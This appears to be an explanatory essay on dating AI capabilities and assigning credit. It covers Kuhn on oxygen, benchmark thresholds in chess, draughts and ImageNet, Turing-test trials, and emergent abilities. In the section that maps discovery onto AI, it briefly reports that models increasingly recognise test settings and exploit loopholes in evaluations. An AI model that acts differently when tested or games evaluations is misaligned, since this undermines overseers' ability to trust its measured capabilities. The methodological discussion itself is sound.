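# Dating AI Capabilities and Assigning Credit When Earlier Systems Did Something Similar

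## Why a capability often has no single first date

Dating an AI capability means finding when an AI system first became able to do a kind of task, such as translating a page or proving a theorem. Assigning credit means naming the people, and perhaps the systems, whose work made that possible. Forecasters need these dates to judge whose predictions about new capabilities were right. Developers need them too. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models once they could no longer rule out that a model might help a novice make a weapon.

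The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, opens with a typical dating claim. According to the report, leading AI systems now pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, write working software from simple instructions, and answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists do. Three years earlier, when ChatGPT launched, such systems "could not reliably do any of these things". The claim is careful, but it gives a three-year window, not a date. It also depends heavily on what "reliably" means, since an older system that passed a law exam one time in five would not contradict it.

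### Terms

An AI *model* is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Today's leading models are networks of simple connected units. During *training*, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called *weights*, when the network makes mistakes. Developers then refine the model (*post-training*) and build software around it. The model and software together form a *system*. A *prompt* is the text or other input that a user gives the system. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and other effort used to bring out what a trained model can do.

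Capabilities are harder to date when they have to be elicited. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more training. Months may therefore pass between a model's training and the first time someone gets it to do a given task, and during that time the capability is *latent*.

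Here, a *capability* is what a system can do on a stated kind of task, under stated conditions, with stated reliability. The *threshold* is the level of performance at which people agree to call the capability present, and the *onset* is when a system first reaches it. Evidence often comes from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, but this evidence can be weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. A *precursor* is an earlier system, method or result that showed part of the capability or supplied part of the idea.

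### Three questions in one

The first date for a capability depends on the standard used and the event counted. To date the first AI system to pass a medical licensing exam, for example, someone has to specify the exam, the pass mark, the number of attempts allowed, and whether the system may search the web. Even then, the day of the successful run will differ from the day of the announcement. Credit is a separate question, and it might go to the team that trained the model, to the researchers who invented its design years before, or in part to a group whose earlier system narrowly failed.

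People who seem to disagree about credit may be using different standards, and they can argue for a long time without noticing. One such argument in the history of chemistry has lasted more than two centuries.

### Who discovered oxygen, and when?

In "Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries", a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn (1962) argued that some discoveries have no exact date. His example was oxygen, which three men have a claim to have discovered.

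Carl Wilhelm Scheele, a Swedish apothecary, was the first to prepare a fairly pure sample of oxygen. *Medical Gas Therapy for Tissue, Organ, and CNS Protection*, a medical review, says he identified the gas in 1771, wrote to Antoine Lavoisier about it in 1774, and submitted his work for publication in 1775, and that the work was in press by 1777. Kuhn sets Scheele aside because others had repeatedly announced the gas by the time he published. *The Oxygen Cascade from Atmosphere to Mitochondria*, a physiological review, gives his low academic profile as another reason he lost *priority*, the standing of having been first, and both reasons may be true.

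Joseph Priestley, an English clergyman and chemist, collected the gas released by heated red oxide of mercury. In 1774 he took it for nitrous oxide, which he already knew. In 1775, after more tests, he called it common air with less than its usual quantity of phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists then believed burning materials gave off.

Lavoisier began his own experiments after Priestley did, possibly because of a hint from him. Early in 1775 he reported that the gas was a purer form of ordinary air. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, a conclusion Priestley never accepted.

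Kuhn considers several ways to decide who discovered oxygen, and when. If collecting the gas is enough, Priestley's claim is weak because his sample was impure, and everyone who ever bottled air had also collected impure oxygen. If the discoverer must recognise the gas, Priestley fails because he mistook it for a different gas in 1774 and for a non-existent one in 1775. Lavoisier also misidentified it in 1775. His work of 1777 looks better, but he still believed that oxygen was a "principle of acidity" and that the gas formed only when this principle united with caloric, a supposed matter of heat. Chemists kept the acidity principle until after 1810 and caloric until the 1860s, so it would be absurd to date the discovery from the first correct theory, when oxygen was a standard substance in chemistry well before they abandoned either idea.

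Laid side by side, the rulings show how far the date and the name follow from the standard:

| What counts as discovering oxygen | Date | Discoverer |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a fairly pure sample | 1771 | Scheele |
| Publishing work on the gas | 1774–1775 | Priestley |
| Recognising it as a distinct gas | by 1777 | Lavoisier |
| Describing it without caloric or the acidity principle | 1860s or later | None of the three |

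Kuhn concludes that the discovery of oxygen has no exact date. Discovering a new sort of thing means recognising "both that something is and what it is", and working out what it is takes time. Oxygen was discovered at some point between 1774 and 1777 or shortly after, and any exact date within that range is arbitrary. He adds that one can never attribute such a discovery to a particular moment, and often cannot attribute it to a particular person.

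None of this stopped the quarrel, which had begun in the 1780s. Early in the nineteenth century, a correspondent signing himself Joannes still expressed surprise, in *Vindication of Mr. Davy's Discoveries*, that another writer could credit Lavoisier when "we undoubtedly are indebted" to Priestley.

The oxygen case also shows how a standard test can hide something new. To test the "goodness" of air, chemists mixed two volumes of the gas with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water, and measured what remained. Common air left about one volume, and any other known gas left more. When Priestley and Lavoisier ran this test on oxygen, both got a residue close to one volume and identified the gas as common air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found almost no residue. Kuhn remarks that by committing himself to the standard procedure,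 Priestley had also committed himself to the view that no gas behaved as oxygen does.

### Predicted and unexpected discoveries

The difficulty does not affect every discovery. In a *Science* article, also from 1962, Kuhn distinguished discoveries that theory had predicted from those that surprised scientists. The philosopher Samuel Schindler (2015), in *Scientific Discovery*, called the predicted kind "what-that" discoveries and the unexpected kind "that-what" discoveries, since scientists know what a predicted thing is before they observe that it exists.

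Nineteenth-century chemists who looked for elements to fill gaps in the periodic table knew what they were looking for. Kuhn wrote that their success was "an occasion only for congratulations, not for surprise". Such discoveries are usually easy to date, and only missing records can prevent a historian from doing so.

Wilhelm Roentgen discovered X-rays after he noticed a screen glowing when it should not have and spent seven weeks finding out why. At least one other investigator had seen the same glow but discovered nothing from it. Kuhn says only that X-rays emerged in Würzburg between 8 November and 28 December 1895. The extended episode can therefore be short, and a seven-week window is precise enough for most purposes.

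In *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, Schindler tested the distinction between unexpected and predicted discoveries on the Nobel Prizes in physics from 1972 to 2024. He found 33 prize citations for the discovery of a new kind of thing or a new property, and classed 19 as unexpected and 14 as predicted. A second coder, working independently, agreed closely. The Nobel Foundation's documents describe all 19 of the unexpected discoveries as surprising and 13 of the 14 predicted ones as expected. The median time from completed discovery to prize was 15.5 years for unexpected discoveries and 7 years for predicted ones. Schindler reads the longer delay as a sign of greater uncertainty about what the scientists had found.

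In Schindler's sample, the confusion after an unexpected discovery was often short. The median gap between the first observation and a correct understanding was one year, though superconductivity took 46. The sample cannot show whether discovery always requires understanding, because the committee may withhold prizes until physicists understand a finding. Schindler acknowledges that less celebrated science may have weaker standards.

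Even a predicted discovery can have two dates. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a particle linked to the origin of mass, in 1964. In July 2012, experimenters at the CERN laboratory announced a particle that looked like it. But rival theories also allowed such particles, and the experimenters did not confirm until March 2013 that theirs had the spin and parity, two properties of a particle, that the standard theory specified. Schindler therefore dates the discovery to March 2013, though in his study of the Nobel Prizes he gives the year as 2012, as most people do.

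Credit for the Higgs boson was harder to settle than the date of its discovery. Several parties claimed to have worked out the theory in the mid-1960s, and only some of them shared in a Nobel Prize. Kuhn thought that predicted discoveries seldom lead to priority disputes. Schindler, in *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery*, takes the Higgs case as evidence that Kuhn was too optimistic.

### How much must the discoverer understand?

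Kuhn denies Priestley the discovery of oxygen because Priestley misunderstood the gas, and he hesitates over Lavoisier for the same reason, but he never says how correct an understanding has to be. Schindler raises this problem with the electron. Physicists usually credit J. J. Thomson with discovering it in 1897, but Thomson did not know that electrons behave partly as waves, which became clear only around 1927. He would not qualify if discovery required a complete understanding, but if it required none, the credit would go to whoever first produced cathode rays, the beams of electrons in a glass tube, decades before him.

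The philosopher Hudson (2001), in *Discoveries, When and By Whom?*, had already proposed a lenient rule. A discoverer must describe the thing well enough to pick it out, even if parts of the description are false, and must demonstrate that something fits the description. Under this rule, Priestley's "highly respirable" air is a good enough description of oxygen even though he explained it with phlogiston, and discoveries have definite dates again. Schindler replies that the rule credits too many people. "The rays that make the glass glow green" also picks out electrons, but nobody thinks the first person to see the glow discovered electrons.

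Schindler's own proposal falls between the two. The discoverer must observe the thing or its direct effects, and must correctly identify enough of its essential properties to distinguish it from everything else known *at the time*. Schindler argues that a negative charge was enough to identify the electron in 1897, because physicists knew of no other negatively charged elementary particle. It would not be enough today, since they know of several. By this rule, Priestley discovered that oxygen exists, and Lavoisier discovered what it is, a chemical substance with a mass of its own.

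The clause about time is useful because it ties the standard to what people knew at the date in question. The appeal to "essential properties" is more doubtful. In *The Change-Driver Account of Scientific Discovery*, Duerr and Holmes Mills (2023) object that it rests on disputed metaphysics and poorly suits fields such as geology and biology, where few things have sharp essences. They also question why one discovery must contain both an observation and an explanation, since they think each can be a discovery with its own date and discoverer. For the expansion of the universe, they credit Slipher, Hubble and Humason with the relation between the distance of galaxies and the reddening of their light, and Lemaître with interpreting it as expansion.

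This is the most practical of the proposals for anyone who has to put a date in a table. "When was oxygen discovered?" has no good answer, but "When did a chemist first publish on the gas?" and "When did a chemist first call it a distinct gas?" do. Schaffer (1986), however, argues in *Scientific Discoveries and the End of Natural Philosophy* that discovery is a status that research communities grant to an event, and that none of his four cases was a single event with an unambiguous author. That seems right about the word "discovery", and it adds the community's acceptance to the things to date.

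### From gases to AI models

Kuhn was writing about natural science, and the application to AI that follows is not his.

Passing a test fixed in advance is like making a predicted discovery. A licensing exam and its pass mark exist before the system does, so everyone knows what would count as success, and the capability dates from the first pass. But the first pass may not show the real capability, for instance if the questions had leaked into the training data, and confirmation may come months later, as it did for the Higgs boson.

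A capability that nobody planned is like an unexpected discovery, and is best dated with a window that runs from the first observation to the first adequate description. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. If a tester sees a model remark that a task looks artificial, it takes further experiments to work out whether the model can recognise tests in general or only repeated a phrase from its training data. The same report warns that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, though an apparent jump can also come from the way researchers score performance.

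Unlike oxygen, which existed long before its discovery, a capability begins at some point, usually in training. An unplanned capability therefore has an onset and a later discovery. Other laboratories must have been producing X-rays for some time before Roentgen without knowing it, and nobody can now rerun their experiments as they stood. But if a developer has kept an old AI model's weights, a researcher can test the model years later to find out whether the capability was already latent. The result depends on elicitation, since the researcher may use prompting methods that nobody had when the model was new. A test with a fixed prompt can also miss a capability, much as the test with a fixed dose of nitric oxide missed oxygen.

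The order of work matters, because people who start from the credit are tempted to choose the standard that favours their candidate. A safer order is this:

1. State the task and the conditions, and choose the threshold.
2. Check the measurements, including whether a sudden rise comes from the system or from the scoring rule.
3. Where there are only scores over time, estimate when the trend crossed the threshold, and how uncertain that estimate is.
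4. Choose the event that gives the date, such as the first successful run, the announcement, the public release or the independent confirmation.
5. Search for precursors, and change the claim if one of them already met the standard.
6. Assign credit separately for the method and for the result, allowing for the fact that several people may have found the same thing independently.
7. Record the standard, the date and the evidence together, so that others can score a forecast against them.

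## Stating the task, the conditions and the level that counts

The claim "AI can play chess" is true but can't be dated, because it doesn't specify a level of play. It covers both a program that follows the rules but loses to every child in a chess club and one that beats the world champion, and the two appeared about forty years apart.

The date assigned to a capability depends on five details of the claim. The claim has to cover a definite range of tasks, such as complete games and not only endgames. It needs a success rate, since one lucky win proves little. It should state how much help people gave and what resources the system used, because a task may need a supercomputer one year and only a laptop ten years later. If it uses a word like "expert", it also needs to say which humans the system is compared with, how much practice they had, and whether they worked under the same rules as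 the system or easier ones.

A good evaluation report already contains most of this. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) break an evaluation into the parts a reader needs to know. These include the system's name and version, whether its developers fine-tuned it (trained it further for some purpose), its settings and tools, its budget of queries or text, the prompts, the scoring and the baselines. They also warn against confusing the quality that testers care about with the number used to measure it.

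Human help is the hardest of the five to specify. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that can add but not multiply. A user can get it to multiply by writing a prompt that explains, with worked examples, how to build multiplication out of additions. It is unclear whether the prompt reveals an ability or creates one. If it creates one, the capability dates from the prompt, not from the model's training. The same question arises when a model uses a calculator or a search engine. Anwar and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, but they leave open which rule would suit. Until someone settles that, the safest course is to date the whole system's capability and list the system's parts.

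### What it takes to have a capability

The field has no agreed definition of a capability. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue that a system must succeed reliably, over many examples of a task, to count as capable of it. A single success isn't enough. They imagine a program that picks every word at random, which could by luck produce any answer that a good model produces, yet nobody would credit it with the ability to answer questions.

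A failure, however, does not prove that the ability is missing. A person who can spot forged vases may miss one in a dark room, and a language model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another. This suggests a second rule, that a model can do a task if there are *some* conditions in which it reliably succeeds. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners work with this rule, but argue that it still credits models with abilities they lack. Suppose a user tells a model to answer "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model has not done the addition. Memorised answers are a more serious case. Researchers who tested GPT-4's grasp of cause and effect on a well-known set of examples found that it had largely memorised the set.

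Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model can do a task if, in some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. More loosely, it would reliably succeed if it tried, though "trying" here doesn't imply intentions or a mind. A tester can check whether the model is trying by changing the question. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. The tester discards the outputs that fail this check and calculates the success rate on the rest.

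If a model has a capability whenever it can perform the task under *some* conditions, a better prompt discovered years later can move the date of that capability back to the day the model's training ended. Evidence that the model had memorised the test can make the date later again. Any date is therefore provisional and should come with a note of the conditions people had tried when they assigned it.

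The check is hard to apply to translation, where almost any change to a sentence changes its correct translation, so there are few harmless changes to test. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that if a model "tries" on only a narrow slice of the examples, a high success rate on that slice is weak evidence. They also don't specify what success rate counts as "reliably", since that depends on the task, and even one success may be too many for a model that might produce hate speech.

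Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who study how to transfer abilities from one model to another, give a definition with a place for the number. A capability is present in a model when

E[m(q, p)] ≥ τ

Here q is a question drawn from a stated range of questions, p is a prompt drawn from a stated range of prompts, m is the model's score, and E is the average over all these questions and prompts. The average must reach the threshold τ, and must still reach it when someone slightly rewords the questions or prompts. A dating claim has to disclose the choice behind each symbol. The comparison group usually enters the formula through τ, for instance when a researcher sets τ to a trained human's score. Resources do not appear in the formula, so the claim has to state them separately.

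The two definitions can give different dates for the same model. Harding and Sharadin ask whether any prompt works, while the formula averages across prompts. The first gives the earlier date and is better for judging what a determined expert could get out of a model. The average is a better guide to what ordinary users would have found.

An average score also hides how reliably a model solves each problem. A score of 50% may come from a model that always solves half the problems, or from one that solves every problem half the time. Anwar and colleagues want researchers to separate three claims: that a capability is completely absent, partially present or robustly present. GPT-4's counting was partially present in this sense, because it was less accurate when the right answer was a number that seldom appears in text, such as 83, than when it was 100. They also propose attaching each claim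 to a domain, in the form "model f has capability g over domain A". A model that reliably adds numbers of up to five digits but fails on longer ones has a robust capability over a small domain. Addition can therefore have an early date for the small domain and a later date for a larger one without contradiction.

The complete absence of a capability is much harder to show. Prompting and fine-tuning can reveal a capability, but as Anwar and colleagues point out, they cannot rigorously establish that a model lacks one. Balasubramanian and colleagues count a capability as absent rather than latent only if the model would need training to acquire it. In one experiment, they measured how a large model's internal activity changed when a prompt asked it to reason step by step, then added a matching change to a smaller model. Without any training, the smaller model's accuracy on a set of competition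 mathematics problems rose from 8.0% to 20.1%. With a threshold of 15%, the smaller model would have been judged to lack the capability until someone tried this technique.

Anyone who claims that a system was the first with a capability assumes that every earlier system lacked it. Usually nobody has tested those earlier systems with the methods that worked on the new one.

### Human levels in chess, draughts and image recognition

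Researchers often use human performance as the threshold. But people's abilities vary greatly, so "human level" is a range that machines may take decades to cross. In 2020, AI Impacts, a group that collects historical data on AI progress, dated several such crossings.

| Task | Level | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | 1957 at the latest |
| Chess | Match win against the world champion | 1997 |
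| Chess | Top machine rating above the best human rating | 2006 |
| Draughts | Beginner | About 1956 to 1961 |
| Draughts | World champion | 1994 |
| Draughts | Weakly solved | 2007 |
| ImageNet | Untrained human | 2012 |
| ImageNet | Trained human | 2015 |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures chess skill with Elo ratings, which are based on a player's results against other rated players. A beginner is rated about 800 and an average player about 1500. The highest human rating on record by 2020 was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point.

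The beginner date is the weakest of the three. It comes from a graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which gives a machine a rating of about 800 in 1957, and AI Impacts could not find Moravec's sources. A second graph, also without sources, puts some machine above 1000 in about 1950, which is hard to reconcile with a chess programming wiki that dates the first complete chess program to around 1957. AI Impacts preferred Moravec's figure, partly because he seemed the more reliable author, but remarked that none of its early sources appeared to be very reliable. The rough conclusion that programs did not spend decades below beginner level probably still holds.

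The two later dates are much better documented but still differ by nine years. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match under tournament conditions. A margin that small is weak evidence about who was stronger, because two equally strong players who draw half their games each have about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match.

A rating draws on many more games than a short match does. In 2006 the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated the program Rybka 1.2 at 2902, while Kasparov, still the highest-rated human, was at 2851. The 51-point gap implies an expected score for Rybka of about 57% per game. So a machine could beat the champion in a short match in 1997, but ratings first placed a machine above every human in 2006. AI Impacts dates the start of superhuman chess to 2006, about 49 years after machines reached beginner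 level.

That choice seems right for the question it addressed, though the year is less exact than it looks. Elo ratings compare players within one pool, and the Swedish list rested largely on games between programs, so a 51-point gap between a machine on that list and a human on another is weak evidence of which was stronger. Deep Blue never played enough public games to earn a dependable rating, and it may already have been as strong as Kasparov. But Deep Blue was a purpose-built supercomputer, whereas Rybka ran on ordinary personal computers, so 1997 would be the wrong year for a claim about what a chess player could buy and use at home, whatever Deep Blue's true strength.

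The human level used for comparison also changes. Carlsen has called the program AlphaZero his hero, and AI Impacts suspects that the human record would be lower if top players could not learn from machines. This does not affect the date here, because Rybka's rating of 2902 was also above Carlsen's later peak. If the ratings were closer, a human record set with the help of machines could delay the date at which machines appear to pass it.

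In draughts it is even harder to say what counts as beating a champion. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies mostly on Wikipedia, notes discrepancies there and calls its data "somewhat unreliable". The first draughts program ran in 1951. Arthur Samuel of IBM showed a better one on television in 1956, and part of the evidence that it reached beginner level is a story that IBM's share price rose fifteen points after a demonstration to shareholders. In 1962 Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion, although he did not win the state title until four years later. The win still showed that the program was clearly beyond beginner level, but the date it reached that level is best given as a range.

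The checkers program Chinook became champion in 1994 when Marion Tinsley, the best player, withdrew from their match because he had pancreatic cancer. They had drawn six games, and Chinook never won a match against him. 1994 is clearly the date Chinook won the title. The six draws also make it a reasonable date for playing about as well as the best human, which is the reading AI Impacts adopts. Claiming that Chinook was better than any human would need other evidence.

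In 2007 a team led by the Canadian computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer weakly solved draughts, meaning it found a way for either side to get at least a draw from the opening position. This standard does not depend on comparison with humans, and no later player can overturn the result. But a program that can never lose from the opening position may not be the best at punishing a weak opponent's mistakes, so some kinds of progress remained possible after 2007.

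The date when AI passed the human level can depend on the scores of a few people, as it does for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the usual test, a system makes five guesses about what a picture shows and scores if one of them is right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates the untrained human level from tests taken by its researchers and some of their friends. Five people scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. They had no time limit, and AI Impacts acknowledges that they were not a random sample. AlexNet was the first contest entry to beat the median, scoring 84.7% in 2012.

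If the best of the five people were the standard, AlexNet would have failed and GoogLeNet, which scored about 93% in 2014, would have passed. The best entry of 2010 scored 71.8%, just below the worst of the five. The date can therefore move by a year or two in either direction depending on which person is used as the standard.

The trained level comes from a single person, the better of two annotators who had studied the categories. That annotator made errors on 5.1% of pictures, and in 2015 a network from He and colleagues made errors on 4.5%. But the annotator had judged only 1,500 pictures, and a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, which is larger than the network's lead of 0.6 points. "About 2015" is a fair date for reaching the trained level, but the data don't support "superhuman in 2015", especially since hardly anyone practises this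 task and nobody knows how well a gifted person could do at it.

### Several tests under one name

Almost everything about the Turing test changes from one trial to the next, unlike chess, where the rules stay fixed and only the level changes. People have announced in more than one decade that a machine passed the test.

Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. He started from a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man pretends to be the woman. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He also predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a forecast about machines, not the pass mark. Later organisers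 turned it into a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30% of the judges.

ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules, was an early candidate for passing as a person, although its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, objected to treating it as one. Anecdotes about people who attributed human qualities to ELIZA don't count as a test, because those people weren't trying to work out whether they were talking to a machine. Researchers did explicitly test whether judges could tell another early program, PARRY, from a person.

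Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that three programmers began developing in Saint Petersburg in 2001, played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. The role gave judges a reason to forgive its bad grammar and gaps in knowledge. At a contest in June 2012, it convinced 29% of the judges that it was human. At another in June 2014, with five-minute conversations, it convinced 33%, and the organiser, Kevin Warwick, declared that it had passed. If the pass mark is 30%, a difference of four percentage points between two panels of judges separates the bot's failure in 2012 from its pass in 2014.

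The chatbot Cleverbot had scored higher earlier but attracted less notice. At a festival in India in 2011, it was rated 59.3% human from 1,334 votes, while the human participants were rated only 63.3%. If the pass mark is half, the achievement dates to 2011, three years before Goostman's supposed first. But Turing asked how the machine compares with a person in the same game, and by that standard Cleverbot came close but fell short.

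*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the best-designed trial so far, and its first results had circulated since 2025. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then had to choose the human. The judges and human witnesses came from two groups, 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, each lasting up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages per game.

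The models played under two kinds of prompt. One was little more than an instruction to convince the judge in a Turing test that the model was human. The other added the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With the persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Without it, the figures dropped to 36% and 38%.

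| System | Design | Length | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | Contest | 5 minutes | Event's panel | 33% of judges thought it human |
| ELIZA, tested as a control | Three-party | 5 minutes | Students and online participants | Chosen over the human in 23% of games |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | Three-party | 5 minutes | Same two groups | 36% |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | Three-party | 5 minutes | Same two groups | 73% |
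| ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, 2026 | Three-party | No limit | 36 Finnish participants | Judges right 47%, wrong 44%, undecided 8% |

ELIZA, a very simple program from the 1960s, won 27% of its games with the online judges, who had to pick one of two participants. Goostman's 33% is not far above that, though the test designs differ too much for a strict comparison.

Whether LLaMa passes depends on whether we count its best prompt or its average. With their best prompts, both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa reached the 50% mark. With equal weight on the two prompts, GPT-4.5 averages about 55% and LLaMa about 47%. The persona also took a good deal of human work, because Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts on seven models. Results varied with the judges too. LLaMa with the persona won 65% of its games against online participants and 45% against students, who may have had more in common with each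 other to ask about.

The number of parties makes a large difference. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. An earlier two-party study found that people took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, and GPT-4o 77% of the time, when the models had a persona. Jones and Bergen consider the three-party version harder, because the judge has a real person for comparison and knows that exactly one partner is a machine. A judge with a single partner may call everyone human. *Who are you?* also describes a two-party game with more than 1.5 million players and two-minute chats, in which players identified a bot correctly 60% of the time.

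The length of the conversation seems to matter less than one might expect, though the evidence is mixed. Jones and Bergen found no significant overall effect of length within their five-minute games, but judges did better against LLaMa in the longer ones. They then ran 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new participants. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and was among the systems that reached at least 50%. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people read group discussions and tried to pick out the human ones. They succeeded 61% of the time and did not do significantly better with longer discussions.

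Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, switched the language to Finnish and expected the model to fail, because training data contains far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. Thirty-six people played three-party games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, each asking at least three questions, and their final verdicts were no better than chance. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and judgements based on language were wrong more often than right. Judges who probed for known weaknesses of language models did better. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the result describes a relation between a model, its prompt and a set of judges, not the model alone. An earlier test among rock climbers supports this conclusion, since the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

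In the Finnish study, the model passed if the judges did not do *significantly* better than chance. Small studies often miss real differences, so a model can pass this test even if judges can tell it from a human more often than chance. With 36 final verdicts, the data are compatible with judges who are right about two times in three. Jones and Bergen guarded against this by including ELIZA, to show that their judges could spot a weak machine, and by testing whether the models won significantly *more* than half their games, which GPT-4.5 did in both groups.

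The best-supported date for a machine passing Turing's own test, which compares a machine with a person, is 2025, though only for short conversations in English. The 2014 date depends on treating Turing's forecast as a pass mark.

### Qualifiers and claims to be first

A claim to be first can also depend on an undefined word. *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of Jones and Bergen's study, calls the study the first "to rigorously test LLMs" (large language models) by Turing's method. But Jones and Bergen cite earlier three-party tests of older language models, in which judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time. The claim therefore depends on "rigorously", and the announcement gives no criterion for it. The announcement also claims that nobody had previously found models judged human as often as real people within Turing's framework. That claim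 is easier to check, because an earlier three-party result at 50% would refute it.

Several claims to be first can all be true if each has a different qualifier. The 1957 chess program has a claim to be the first complete one. Deep Blue was the first machine to beat a reigning world champion in a match, and Rybka was the first whose rating on the Swedish list exceeded the best human's. In 2017 AlphaZero reached a rating of nearly 3500 with a learning method that also mastered shogi (Japanese chess), so its developers could claim the first *general* system at a superhuman level. Readers get confused when a headline drops the qualifiers and shortens all these claims to "first computer to master chess".

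"General-purpose" describes the range of tasks a system can do, and that range has no natural boundary. AlphaZero looks general compared with Deep Blue but narrow compared with a chatbot that can also write a letter. Readers can check a claim of generality more easily if it lists the tasks.

"Fully autonomous" is a claim about human help, and "fully" can easily overstate it. In the Finnish test, the model wrote its own persona prompt, so someone could call its performance more autonomous than GPT-4.5's. But the researchers asked for the prompt and described the game to the model. In each round, their software also told the model to write about as many words as the human had written, which removed a clue that might have given it away. Segersven and Henttonen report this help openly, and none of it is improper. Since autonomy is a matter of degree, a list of what people contributed is more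 informative than the word "autonomous".

One way to judge a qualifier is to delete it and see which system would then be first. Without "three-party", the first system to fool half the judges would be GPT-4, in the two-party test, or even Cleverbot. There is a good reason to exclude them, since the three-party design guards against judges who call everyone human and separates systems that the easier test does not distinguish. If the only reason to exclude an earlier system is that it came earlier, the qualifier serves only to secure the claim of being first. "Modern" needs scrutiny because it can exclude systems for their age alone.

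Timing also helps in judging a qualifier. Segersven and Henttonen registered their prediction before the games and expected Finnish to make the test harder, so they cannot have picked "in Finnish" afterwards to rescue a weak result. A qualifier that appears only after someone has pointed out a precursor deserves more suspicion, and so does a series of qualifiers that each exclude exactly one known rival.

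A claim is often clearer without the word "first". For example, a writer can report that American students and online participants picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human in 73% of five-minute conversations, after researchers told it to play a shy young person who uses slang. A reader who knows of an earlier system can compare it on each of these details.

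## Checking whether a sudden jump comes from the system or the measure

Scores on a test can stay near zero for years and then jump because the systems suddenly improved, or because they improved steadily and the test gives credit only for perfect answers. Anyone who dates a capability from such a curve has to find out which of the two happened.

### Emergent abilities

The argument over such jumps began with large language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They plotted scores from earlier work, covering eight tasks and five families of models, against the amount of computation used in training. In each plot, scores stayed near random guessing until the models reached a certain size, then rose well above it. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, the GPT-3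 models scored close to zero until they reached about 2×10²² training operations and 13 billion parameters (the network's weights). The LaMDA models made the same jump only at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If that is right, a developer might train a larger model and find that it had acquired a dangerous ability without warning.

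The plots show model size, which can't simply be converted into a date. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat random guessing, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and design as possible reasons. An ability may therefore have first appeared before or after someone built a model of the size where the plot shows the jump.

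"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also raises the main objection to its own claim, which is that a test requiring an exact match with a long answer can hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the paper measured the *loss*, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The loss improved even among small models whose scores had not moved. But the paper considers exact-match scoring an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an answer.

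### The reply: all-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this objection into a mathematical model. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p of getting a token right then rises smoothly too. If an answer has L tokens and the test requires all of them to be right, then

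probability of full success ≈ p^L

As p rises, the chance of full success stays near zero over much of the range and then rises sharply, especially when L is large. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line.

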